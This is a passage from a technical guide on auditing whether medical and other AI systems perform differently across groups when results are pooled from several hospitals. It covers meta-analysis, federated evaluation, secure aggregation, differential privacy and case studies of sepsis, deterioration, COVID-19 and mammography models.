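The multiplier t depends on the number of sites and is 3.18 for four. When every site has the same standard error s, the estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed gaps minus s², or zero if this difference is negative. The table applies these formulas to two invented sets of four hospitals, all with standard errors of 3 points.

| | Similar gaps | Varied gaps |
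|---|---|---|
| Observed gaps (points) | 12, 10, 11, 13 | 0, 2, 22, 22 |
| Average gap | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Between-site standard deviation | 0 | 12 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 7 to 16 | −8 to 31 |
| 95% prediction interval | 7 to 16 | −31 to 54 |

The similar gaps suggest a cause that all four hospitals share, most likely the system itself. The varied gaps suggest a local factor, such as a threshold, a scanner or the way staff respond to warnings. In that case, the auditor should ask what the two hospitals with 22-point gaps have in common.

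Neither inference is certain. Four hospitals could share a faulty way of recording the outcome, which would produce similar gaps even if the system worked equally well for both groups. A fault in the software might also appear only with one make of scanner, and the gap would then vary between hospitals even though the developer was responsible. With so few sites, an estimate of zero for τ is also uncertain, and the similar gaps are compatible with a true between-site standard deviation of up to about 4 points.

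The prediction interval for the varied gaps is so wide that it is almost useless. Debray and colleagues warn that this is usual with fewer than ten studies. The calculation also assumes that true gaps follow a bell curve, but these four fall into two clusters. A chart of the individual results would be more informative than the interval.

With more studies, prediction intervals can show problems that an average hides. Debray and colleagues combined tests of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, in more than 100,000 coronary bypass patients. Its average AUROC was 0.79, with a prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.84, so it should rank patients by risk fairly well in most places. But actual deaths averaged only 53% of the number predicted, and the prediction interval for that ratio ran from 19% to 146%, so a hospital couldn't tell from the average whether the score would overstate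 or understate its own patients' risk.

The two kinds of interval also differ in *Prognostic risk models for incident hypertension*, which combined 19 results for the Framingham model that predicts who will develop high blood pressure. The confidence interval for the average AUROC was 0.72 to 0.80, but the prediction interval was 0.57 to 0.88. At 0.57, the model would be little better than chance. These intervals are for overall performance, but the same calculation works for a gap between groups.

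### Small sites and misleading statistics

If a system finds 90% of cases in one group and 80% in the other, a hospital needs about 280 true cases from each group to estimate the gap with a standard error of 3 points. With 20 from each, the standard error is about 11 points, and chance alone could easily produce gaps as different as 0, 2, 22 and 22. The auditor couldn't tell whether the gap really varied between hospitals.

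The usual formula for the standard error can fail at very small sites. If a hospital has two cases in each group and the system finds all four, the formula gives zero, and the hospital would get unlimited weight if τ were also zero. A model fitted directly to the counts avoids this. For AUROC, *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* plans to combine results on a log-odds scale, because a simulation study found that this scale suited the method's assumptions better. An auditor who wants the gap in percentage points has to convert the final result back.

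The weights also affect what the average describes. Suppose a large hospital's standard error is 2 points and a small one's is 10. The large hospital gets 25 times the small one's weight if τ is zero, but less than twice its weight if τ is 12 points. The random-effects average is therefore closer to the gap at a typical hospital than to the gap for a typical patient. If one huge hospital has no gap and many small ones have large gaps, those two figures will differ greatly, and the auditor should report both.

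Many analysts report I², the share of the variation in results that is due to real differences rather than chance. *Prediction intervals reporting in orthodontic meta-analyses* warns that I² depends on sample size. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points and each site's estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points, I² is 94%. With standard errors of 5 points, I² is 14%, although the true gaps vary just as much. The between-site standard deviation is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the gap.

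A low I² is also a poor reason to assume that every site has the same gap. *Atherogenic lipid indices and diabetic retinopathy in type 2 diabetes*, a meta-analysis of diabetes studies, used a random-effects model regardless of I² because its authors expected real differences between the studies. Auditors of an AI system can usually expect real differences between sites too.

### What has to match before pooling

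Sites can report different results because they measured different things, so the auditor first needs to know which version of a model each site uses. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the original. Across the four health systems in their study, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version. If one group's hospitals tended to upgrade later, pooling results from both versions would create a gap between groups. Knowing the version isn't enough here, because each of the four systems had tuned the new version on its own past patients.

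The threshold needs the same care, because one threshold can find different shares of cases at different organisations. To find 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need a threshold of 14 on the model's scale from 0 to 100, while Emory would need 37. A shared threshold of 25 would therefore find fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

Whether thresholds should match depends on the purpose of the audit. To learn what happened to patients, the auditor should use the threshold each hospital used. To study the software, the auditor can ask hospitals for the scores and apply a common threshold, or set each hospital's threshold to reach the same overall sensitivity, as Wong and colleagues did. Setting equal sensitivity hides differences in overall sensitivity between hospitals, so it can't measure the between-site part of a sensitivity gap.

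The reference label should suit its purpose. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on the same 198,494 hospital visits using three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Mainly used for | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
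| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of definition alone changed AUROC by 9 points. The difference between Black and white patients was 3 to 5 points, depending on the definition. Two hospitals that used different definitions could therefore appear to differ by more than the gap the auditor was looking for.

Even with a shared definition, results may not be comparable if sites collect data differently. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a database that combines 15 studies of head injuries. The studies classified injuries differently and recorded outcomes at different times. Some had lower death rates, possibly because they had excluded the most severely injured patients.

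Group categories are often hard to reconcile. Adu Bonsu had to combine two hospital databases with different lists of races and ethnicities, so he merged the detailed categories into broader ones and put undocumented answers into "Unknown/Other". Merging can hide a gap that affects only one of the original categories. The same label can also cover different people. Wong and colleagues counted "Asian Indian" patients under "other", while Dutta and colleagues' "other" category doesn't include them, so they probably counted such patients as Asian. Pooling the two studies' figures for Asian patients would then mix two definitions of the group.

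Finally, sites have to count the same kind of event. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that, at the same threshold, it detected 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases when they counted hospital stays, but its sensitivity was 19% when they counted individual scores over the whole stay. If one hospital counted stays and another counted scores, the model would appear to perform much worse at the second hospital even if it performed equally well at both.

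When a site can't supply matching data, the auditor can leave it out of the main analysis and check whether adding it changes the result. If sites differ in a known way, such as software version, the auditor can also divide them into sets and analyse each set separately. Adjusting for the difference statistically is less reliable when there are few sites, because each version or definition may appear at only one or two of them.

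### Counting the same person more than once

A patient may visit one hospital several times or move between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays by 25,760 patients. A repeat visit adds less information than a visit by a new patient, because a system that misses a patient's illness once may miss it again for the same reason.

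Treating repeat visits by the same person as independent cases makes results look too certain. Suppose a system finds 32 of 40 cases, but the 40 cases are 20 people counted twice, with the same result each time. The margin of error appears to be plus or minus 12 points, when it should be about 18. If people in one group return more often, a few of them can also dominate that group's result. The auditor can count one visit per person, or keep all the visits and use a method that allows for repeats, as Dutta and colleagues did when calculating their confidence intervals.

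Patients who appear at more than one site are harder to find because each hospital has only its own records. A transferred patient might count as a missed case at one hospital and a detected one at another. Both counts may be correct if the auditor is counting hospital stays, but they describe the same person. Matching people across sites requires a shared identifier and, if the hospitals can't exchange names, a secure way to compare records. If matching is impossible, the auditor can ask how many patients in each group arrived by transfer and test how much the result changes without them.

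### Sites that choose to take part

A pooled audit covers only the sites that contributed data, and these may differ from the rest. Hospitals with good data teams may be more willing to join, and they may also be better at setting up the system. Others may join because they already suspect a problem. Suppose 50 hospitals use a system, and the gap is 3 points at the ten that volunteer and 12 points at the rest. The average gap across all 50 is 10.2 points, but more data from the volunteers would only make the estimate of 3 points more precise. The prediction interval would also be misleading, because it is valid only if other hospitals resemble those in the audit.

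More than 700 hospitals used the new sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues' study covered only four large health systems, all able to run their own evaluation. Two of the systems each contributed data from a single academic hospital that treats complex cases, and the model did worse there than in the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. An average of the four would therefore depend on how many hospitals of each kind happened to take part.

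Selection can also happen within sites, for example if a hospital submits data only on patients whose diagnosis it has confirmed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* warns that comparisons between groups may then be invalid unless the auditor states how people entered the data. The best possible model should still be calibrated for the people left out if inclusion depends only on characteristics the model already uses, but this is not guaranteed if inclusion depends on the outcome itself.

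The best protection against an unrepresentative sample is to start with a full list of the developer's customers, draw a random sample that includes large and small sites of each type, and record which sites refuse. The auditor can then compare the sites that joined with those that refused on size, location and the patients they serve. Weighting can correct for differences in these characteristics, but not for differences in unrecorded ones, such as how carefully staff maintain the system.

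The auditor can also calculate how much the missing hospitals could change the average gap. Suppose the hospitals that take part have an average gap of 3 points, and no other hospital's gap could exceed 20 points in either direction. If 40 of the 50 hospitals take part, the average gap across all 50 must be between −1.6 and 6.4 points. If only 10 take part, it could be anywhere from −15.4 to 16.6 points.

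## Combining results without sharing personal records

An auditor can often measure a gap across many hospitals without seeing any patient's record, because most measures require only counts. Measuring a gap in selection rates requires four counts from each site, as in the previous section. Measuring a gap in sensitivity requires the same four counts, but only for people who turned out to have the condition.

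| Measure | What each site sends for each group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected, people not selected |
| Sensitivity | True cases flagged, true cases missed |
| Specificity | People without the condition flagged, and not flagged |
| Calibration | For each band of predicted risk: number of people, total predicted risk, number who had the outcome |
| AUROC | For each band of scores: people with the condition, people without it |

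AUROC is harder to combine across sites because it compares pairs of people, and the two people in a pair may be at different hospitals. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) solves this by having each site count how many scores fall in each band. Suppose the sites' combined counts for one group are as follows.

| Score | Ill people | Healthy people |
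|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 5 | 400 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 15 | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 200 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 50 | 100 |

An ill person in a higher band must have scored above a healthy person in a lower one. The auditor counts each pair within the same band as half right, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. But 17.5% of the pairs share a band, so the exact figure could be anywhere from 0.72 to almost 0.90. With 100 bands that each hold the same number of people, the error would be at most about half a percentage point. If the sites send a separate set of bands for each group, the auditor can also calculate the cross-group AUROCs.

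When sites share only counts, the auditor must choose the groups and measures in advance. An auditor who asked for counts by sex can't later examine women over 80 without going back to every site. The auditor also can't look for duplicate patients or miscoded diagnoses.

Counts can also reveal personal information. If a hospital reports one sepsis case among its Pacific Islander patients, a nurse who knows of only one such patient learns that person's diagnosis. Narrow score bands cause the same problem, since many will contain one person or nobody. A common safeguard is to withhold small counts, such as those below 10. But in the audit of fifty hospitals described earlier, each hospital had about two true cases from the minority group, so every hospital would withhold its count and the auditor would receive no data on these 100 cases.

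### Sending the test to the data

Counts are comparable only if every site calculates them the same way. In federated evaluation, the organisers send the same software to each site, which runs it on its own records and returns only the results.

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI. A hospital downloads three software packages. One converts its records into a common format and checks them for errors, another runs the model, and the last compares the model's predictions with the reference labels. The hospital then inspects the results file and decides whether to upload it. The software needs no network connection while it runs, which makes it easier for the hospital to see exactly what information will leave its systems.

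The organisers of a competition to outline brain tumours in scans used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gave them more than four times as many test cases as an earlier competition's test set. The models did well on average, but their performance dropped at some hospitals, and even the top-ranked model failed on individual patients. An auditor who received only the overall average would have missed this, so the results file should contain counts for each group at each site.

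If a developer sends out a model, a recipient might copy it or use it to reconstruct some of its training data. MedPerf leaves developers to protect against this themselves. Some developers offer their models only as an online service, so a hospital has to send patient data to that service to test them. Legal agreements can also take months, although Karargyris and colleagues expect standard terms to shorten the process.

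When a hospital already uses the system, it has stored the outputs its patients received, so the auditor can often send only the code that counts errors, without the model. This is usually a better test of what happened to patients than rerunning the model, which shows how the current software performs on tidy records. The stored outputs also reflect old versions, missing inputs and local settings.

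### Adding figures that nobody else can see

A hospital may not want even the auditor to know how many cases its system missed. Secure aggregation lets the auditor learn the total across all hospitals without learning any one hospital's count.

In one common method, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three hospitals missed 2, 0 and 3 cases. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 15, and the second and third on 70.

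| | True figure | What the hospital sends |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 2 | 2 + 40 + 15 = 57 |
| Hospital 2 | 0 | 0 − 40 + 70 = 30 |
| Hospital 3 | 3 | 3 − 15 − 70 = −82 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The random numbers cancel when the submissions are added together, and a single submission is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know them. Real systems use far larger numbers and can recover if a site drops out halfway.

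The total itself can still reveal an individual input. Cormode and Markov point out that anyone who knows all the inputs but one can subtract them from the total to find the last. Hospitals 1 and 2 could find hospital 3's figures this way by sharing their own with each other. An auditor who repeats the audit after one new hospital joins could also find that hospital's figures, if the others' haven't changed.

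Hiding each site's counts also limits the audit. As the two-hospital example in the previous section showed, a gap in the total may come from differences between sites, and the auditor can't tell from the total alone. Sites can partly solve this by submitting three more figures for secure addition: their own gap, its square and its squared standard error. From these sums, the auditor can calculate the average gap within sites and estimate how much the gap varies between sites beyond sampling error. But the auditor still can't tell which sites have the largest gaps, or notice if one has entered its figures in the wrong columns.

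### Noise that hides one person

Differential privacy limits what published figures can reveal about any one person, even to someone who already knows everything about everyone else. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, so that the result would have been almost as likely without that person's record:

P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped, and for every possible result. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. For a count to which each person adds at most one, publishers often add Laplace noise with mean zero and standard deviation √2 / ε.

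| ε | Most that one record can multiply the probability of any result | Standard deviation of the noise on one count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 14 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.14 |

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) gives typical values of the differential privacy parameter ε as 0.01 to about 1.1, but notes that values up to 10 occur in practice and that Apple has reported using 4 or 8. An organisation that says it uses differential privacy without giving its ε therefore reveals little about how well it protects people.

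The total contains less noise when noise is added once to the combined count than when each organisation adds noise to its own count. Suppose 25 hospitals each add noise to their own count at an ε of 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 14. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total is √25, or five, times as large, at about 71. If the hospitals first combine their exact counts by secure aggregation and noise is added once to the result, the standard deviation stays at about 14.

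If a central server adds that noise, it sees the exact total first. Cormode and Markov describe a method that avoids this by having each site add a small random amount, drawn so that the sum of these amounts has the same distribution as a single draw of Laplace noise. Secure aggregation then hides the individual submissions, which would be poorly protected on their own. The protection weakens if some sites leave out their share of the noise.

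### Why small groups lose the most accuracy

The noise on a count is the same size whether the count is 60 or 9,000. Suppose that across the 25 hospitals, the model found 60 of the 100 true cases from a small group and 9,000 of the 10,000 from everyone else. The hospitals publish how many cases the model found and missed in each group. Each patient is counted only once, so an ε of 0.1 for each count still gives 0.1 overall.

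| Standard deviation of the error in sensitivity | Small group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| From chance alone, without noise | 5 points | 0.3 points |
| From noise added once | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| From noise added by each of 25 hospitals | 50 points or more | 0.6 points |

Without noise, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-point gap runs from about 20 to 40 points. Adding noise once widens it to about 8 to 52 points, so the auditor can still tell that the model performs worse for the small group, but not by how much. If every hospital adds its own noise, the figure for the small group is useless, while the figure for everyone else is still accurate to within about a point. A report could therefore truthfully describe the audit as accurate overall, even though it gives no useful information about the small group the audit was meant to help.

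Breaking results down by more characteristics requires more noise. Separate tables for five characteristics, such as sex, age and ethnicity, would include each patient five times. To keep ε at 0.1 overall, the hospitals would need five times as much noise in each table. Repeat visits also require more noise, unless the hospitals count only one visit per person. An auditor studying a small group should therefore use most of the privacy budget on the one or two most important comparisons.

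Cormode and Markov found good accuracy with more than 10,000 participants, but their participants are typically individual phones or computers, and in their simplified results they assume similar numbers of positive and negative cases. A group with 100 true cases is far from those conditions. *Federated Survival Analysis with Node-Level Differential Privacy* (2025), which applies differential privacy to survival curves from several sites, warns that accuracy may fall when ε is below 0.5 or the sites' data differ greatly.

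### Apple's digital identity cards

In 2022 Apple released a feature that lets people in some American states store a driving licence or identity card on their phones. The state checks each request and might turn down some groups more often than others, so Apple asks users for details such as their sex and age range. If they agree, their phones respond to approved queries, and Apple and the state receive only totals with random noise added.

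The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, discussed this approach with 38 experts in two online workshops. *Eyes Off My Data*, by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough, reports the conclusions. Several experts approved of Apple's decisions to delete the data after 90 days and to explain clearly what users would share. The paper recommends both adding noise to the data on each person's phone, so that people needn't trust the company, and using secure aggregation.

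It also warns that strong privacy protections can hide small groups. In its example, 20 of 500 people belong to a religious sect, and all 20 might have to agree to share their data in the same period before anyone could analyse them as a group. Keeping data for longer would help, but it would also expose people to more questions and make them easier to identify.

The paper's two concerns conflict more than it acknowledges. Suppose each of the 500 phones reports whether its owner belongs to the sect, but gives the wrong answer 27% of the time (an ε of 1). About 144 phones would report membership. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it, but the corrected estimate of 20 members has a standard deviation of about 21. The analyst couldn't tell whether the sect had any members, let alone whether the state turned them down more often. Noise added once to the exact total would have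 a standard deviation of only 1.4. If phones use secure aggregation to hide their answers, each can add much less noise, so for small groups the choice between these designs matters more than the exact value of ε.

Villeneuve and colleagues suggest that a small group might support weaker privacy protections in return for a more accurate audit. This is reasonable if the group's members make the choice themselves, because they bear both the risk of exposure and the harm of an undetected gap.

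Many of the experts' reservations concerned social problems that better mathematics wouldn't resolve. A form that offers only "male" and "female" miscounts non-binary people, even if a phone transmits the answer securely. People who fear the authorities may refuse to take part. Companies could also cite fairness to justify collecting more and more details about people's lives, and users have little say over what counts as unfair treatment. The experts considered private collection insufficient on its own, and the paper argues that companies shouldn't collect demographic data without a clear purpose and a plan for using it responsibly.

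The paper collects expert opinion and doesn't test how well Apple's system worked or whether the system found any gaps. Apple gives money to the Partnership on AI, and an Apple employee was on the partnership's board when the paper came out. The partnership says it paid for the study itself and that corporate donors don't direct its projects.

### Releasing artificial records

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose P2NIA, a method that gives the auditor a whole dataset instead of totals. The auditor tells the company which group to examine and how many records to provide. The company runs its model on real people's records, adds the predictions, and either scrambles the entries at random or generates artificial records with similar statistics. It sends the resulting dataset to the auditor once, and the auditor calculates the gap.

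The main benefit is that the records resemble the people the company serves. An outside auditor who invents test cases or borrows them from elsewhere can get the wrong answer even if the company answers honestly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The true gap in selection rates between men and women was 1 percentage point. When they measured it with people from other states, the estimate was off by 13 points on average.

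They then tested P2NIA on two sets of American census data, mostly at an ε of 10. The artificial records gave much smaller errors than an audit with invented cases, for gaps in both selection rates and error rates. Scrambled records did about as well as the invented cases or better. But the invented cases were a weak baseline, because the simulated auditor chose each characteristic at random, which created many unrealistic people. An ε of 10 also gives weak privacy protection, since one person's record could make a result 22,026 times as likely. Estimates became less accurate as ε fell, and on one dataset the artificial records gave unstable results at intermediate values.

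Artificial records also preserve only the relationships their designers chose to keep. In these tests, the designers kept the relationships between the group, the true outcome and the model's prediction, along with 12 randomly chosen pairs of columns. An auditor could use such records to compare men with women, but might find a false gap, or miss a real one, among women over 60 with a particular job. This makes the records a poor basis for subgroup discovery. The auditor also has to trust the company, because it selects and processes the records.

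### Checking each participant against its own past

AUDITOPUS, Biswas and colleagues' method for jointly auditing a language model, has no central organiser. Each auditor passes its four counts, as running totals, to a few others, who pass them on. In the test with 20 honest auditors described earlier, the model labelled 21% of comments about Christians and 44% of comments about Muslims as toxic, and the summed counts recovered this true gap of 23 points.

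A dishonest participant can distort the sum by reporting false counts. The usual remedy is to take the median of the participants' results or to drop the most extreme ones. But both methods also discard results from honest participants with unusual data, such as a hospital that treats most of a minority group's patients. In one test with no dishonest participants, a model with a 15-point gap was wrongly rated fair in 15% of runs using the median and in 20% of runs when extreme results were dropped.

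AUDITOPUS instead compares each participant's new report with its own earlier ones. An honest auditor draws every batch of inputs from the same collection, so the mix of groups and the rate of positive decisions should change only by chance. For each of these, the other auditors calculate how many standard deviations the new report is from what the past ones predict. They take the largest result, S, up to a maximum of 8, and multiply the new counts by:

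Weight = 1 / (1 + S)²

Suppose an auditor's past reports show positive decisions for 20% of group A. In a new batch of 150 inputs from that group, about 30 should be positive, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If the auditor reports 60, S is about 6.1 and the batch counts for only 2% of its size. The formula also reduces the weight of honest auditors' batches, since a batch one standard deviation off counts for a quarter of its size. This does little harm as long as it affects all honest auditors about equally.

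Biswas and colleagues tested the defence on a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. They added between 1 and 19 dishonest participants to 20 honest ones, and counted a model as fair if the estimated gap was within 5 points. All the models they audited had larger gaps.

| Method | Unfair model passed as fair | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 97% of runs | 15.8 points |
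| Median | 24% | 13.5 points |
| Dropping extreme results | 41% | 9.0 points |
| AUDITOPUS | 3% | 3.4 points |

AUDITOPUS failed only on the model with a true gap of 6.3 points, where a small error is enough to change the verdict. With 19 dishonest participants, it wrongly passed that model in 20% of runs. It never wrongly passed a model with a true gap of 15 or 27 points.

These results depend on several assumptions. The organisers must approve every participant, so that nobody can join under several names, and the dishonest participants must not work together. The model's owner must answer the auditors as it would answer ordinary users. The defence detects only changes, so it would miss a hospital that had recorded patients' ethnicity wrongly from the start.

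The method also needs a lot of data. Each auditor sent 300 queries per round for up to 150 rounds. This is feasible for selection rates, because anyone with enough inputs can query the model. But sensitivity can only be measured on true cases, and a hospital that sees two a year from a group has no history of sensitivity estimates to check.

Frequent reports on small batches also reveal more about individuals than one yearly total. Biswas and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy or running the checks on encrypted data. But with differential privacy at an ε of 0.1, the noise it adds would have a standard deviation of 14, almost three times the chance variation of 4.9 in the example above. The check would then flag many honest reports unless it allowed for the noise. Encrypted checks would avoid that problem but take more computing. For a few dozen hospitals that already trust one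 auditor, a contract that lets the auditor see exact counts and forbids their publication may protect small groups better than either method.

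## What evaluations across several organisations have found

Several multi-hospital studies have looked for performance gaps using simpler arrangements than these. In some, one health system owned all the hospitals and already held their records. In others, hospitals sent de-identified records to a research network, or analysed their own patients and shared only the results.

### A COVID-19 tool in twelve hospitals

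In November 2020, M Health Fairview, a health system in Minnesota, began using an AI tool at its 12 hospitals to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) tracked the tool's performance. Between January and March 2021, the tool scored 5,335 X-rays from patients not known to be infected, 258 of them from patients who turned out to have the virus.

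The tool's AUROC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.73). At two other health systems, it was 0.72 and 0.76. It had been above 0.95 on public collections of X-rays, which was a large overestimate. On a separate set of 1,638 images, the tool was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% and 68.6% for two radiologists.

The final version of the study (2022) reports higher sensitivity in men (P = 0.01) and higher specificity in women (P = 0.001). A shared threshold produces this pattern when one group tends to get higher scores whether or not its members are ill. Sensitivity was also higher in Asian patients (P = 0.002) and Black patients (P = 0.046) than in white patients, although the result for Black patients wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two comparisons. The tool gave higher scores to severe cases, so if Asian and Black patients were sicker when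 they had their X-rays, it would have found more of their infections without working any better for them.

The 258 cases average about 21 per hospital, too few for any single hospital to have detected these differences in that time. But the published results don't show whether the gaps were similar at all 12 hospitals. The gap between men and women could also change with the threshold, and *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the tool, recommends a separate threshold for each institution.

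### Early warnings that a patient is getting worse

Hospitals use many early-warning scores that nobody has tested in important groups of patients, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. One widely used score is the Deterioration Index from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. Epic did not report the score's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex at the time Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*.

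M Health Fairview ran the index at eight hospitals from January to May 2021 without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores couldn't affect patients' outcomes. In 1,436 of 13,918 hospital stays, the patient went on to need a ventilator or intensive care, or died.

The index detected a smaller share of these deteriorations in American Indian and Alaska Native patients than in white patients, with a sensitivity ratio of 0.64. The ratio for Black patients was 1.21. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had only 33 deteriorations across all eight hospitals, or about four per hospital. If the index found half of the deteriorations in white patients, it would have found about 11 of these 33. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 20% to 50%, which just reaches the rate for white patients, so chance could explain the gap. Byrd and colleagues did no formal tests and call the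 comparison exploratory. Pooling the data revealed a possible gap that no hospital could have identified alone, but there were too few cases to confirm it.

The sensitivity ratio for patients under 60 compared with older patients was even lower, at 0.56, but warnings about younger patients were 1.56 times as likely to be correct. These figures suggest that a given score meant a higher risk in a younger patient, so a lower threshold for younger patients would have found more of their deteriorations. Byrd and colleagues added each group's ratios for sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUROC to summarise its results. By that total, the index performed better for younger patients than for older ones, although it found only about half as large a share of younger patients' deteriorations.

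Sensitivity was also lower for patients who declined to give their ethnicity, with a ratio of 0.76. An auditor who excluded everyone without a recorded ethnicity would have missed this.

A study of CHARTwatch, an early-warning system on the general wards of one large academic hospital, found that sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood, while specificity was lowest in the oldest patients. The researchers couldn't examine combinations of these characteristics because too few patients died or went to intensive care. They also lacked reliable records of race and used neighbourhood figures instead.

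But they could study what staff did after a warning. Among high-risk homeless patients, the share with a new order about resuscitation rose from 2.7% before the system's introduction to 27.5% afterwards, with no significant change among other patients. The study compared two periods, so something other than the system may have contributed to the rise. Still, an auditor who collected only counts of true and false positives from many hospitals wouldn't have seen the rise.

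### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They trained a model on data up to 2018 to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then tested it on later patients. The study simulated deployment, so no doctor received the predictions.

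| Diagnosis group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Infectious and parasitic diseases | 0.87 |
| Circulatory diseases | 0.86 |
| Respiratory diseases | 0.82 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 0.77 |
| Other health factors, mostly palliative care | 0.75 |

Performance also varied by age but was consistent between men and women. An auditor who compared only men and women would have missed a 12-point difference between diagnosis groups. *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025) reports a larger difference for another early-warning score, with an AUROC of 0.87 in medical patients and 0.68 in surgical patients.

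The standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 in the Toronto figures describe how much the results changed when the researchers retrained the model five times. They don't include the chance variation from having a limited number of patients, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Adding diagnosis codes to the model's inputs improved its overall performance but widened the gaps between diagnosis groups, which influenced the researchers' decision to leave the codes out. That is a good decision if the codes made predictions worse for some patients. If the codes improved predictions for every group, but by different amounts, leaving them out narrowed the gaps by making predictions worse for every group.

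Each hospital had about 20,000 patients on average, so one hospital could probably have found the gaps between common diagnoses alone. The researchers needed data from several hospitals to discover that models trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community hospitals, but not the reverse. When they moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. This may be partly because community hospitals admitted more people from nursing homes.

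Combining the hospitals could also have hidden a local problem. At one hospital, AUROC for patients with nervous system diseases fell by 0.26 at the same time as a change in how often doctors ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure. If the other six hospitals had no such drop, the average across all seven would have fallen by only about 0.04.

### Sepsis warnings at four health systems

Wong and colleagues also checked the new version of the Epic Sepsis Model for gaps by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Each of the four health systems analysed its own patients' data without sharing it with the others. AUROC was closely related to how common sepsis was in a group. Beyond that relationship, the researchers saw no major sign that the model worked better or worse for any group.

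This result is reassuring but limited. The researchers looked for departures from a trend, so the model could still have served patients in a group with a high rate of sepsis worse than others. They also compared AUROCs rather than the share of cases the model found at the thresholds in use. Some groups were small at every site. The four sites had 32, 68, 68 and 30 sepsis cases in Asian patients, for example. With 30 cases and a sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points in either direction. Pooling all 198 cases would reduce it to about 7 points, but the combined figure would describe four locally tuned versions of the model.

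Combining studies of the original version of the model showed that its overall performance was lower than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers 922,754 patients or hospital stays and gives an average AUROC of 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. I² was 99.7%, which partly reflects the large samples.

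### Breast screening in Britain

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on X-rays from 115,973 women screened by five British services in 2015 and 2016. The researchers, some of whom worked for Google, followed the women's records for 39 months to include cancers that the original screening had missed. The AI found 54.1% of the 2,001 cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

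Kelly and colleagues report no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation or breast density, but their main comparison was between the AI and the human reader within each group. If both found 60% of cancers in one group and 40% in another, this comparison would show no disparity. It is useful for checking whether replacing a human reader would make any group worse off, but it doesn't establish that the AI works equally well for everyone.

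Even with data from five services, the results for two groups were inconclusive. For women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points below the human reader's, with an interval from 16 points below to no difference. The data included 1,132 of these women, about 20 of whom would have had cancer if it was as common among them as among everyone else. For women in the most deprived neighbourhoods, the interval ran from 10 points below the human reader's sensitivity to 24 points above it.

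*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had the same difficulty with 45,602 women. Of its 29 groups, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers. With 300 cancers and a sensitivity of 50%, the margin of error is almost 6 percentage points either way, more than the 5-point difference Kelly and colleagues had decided to tolerate.

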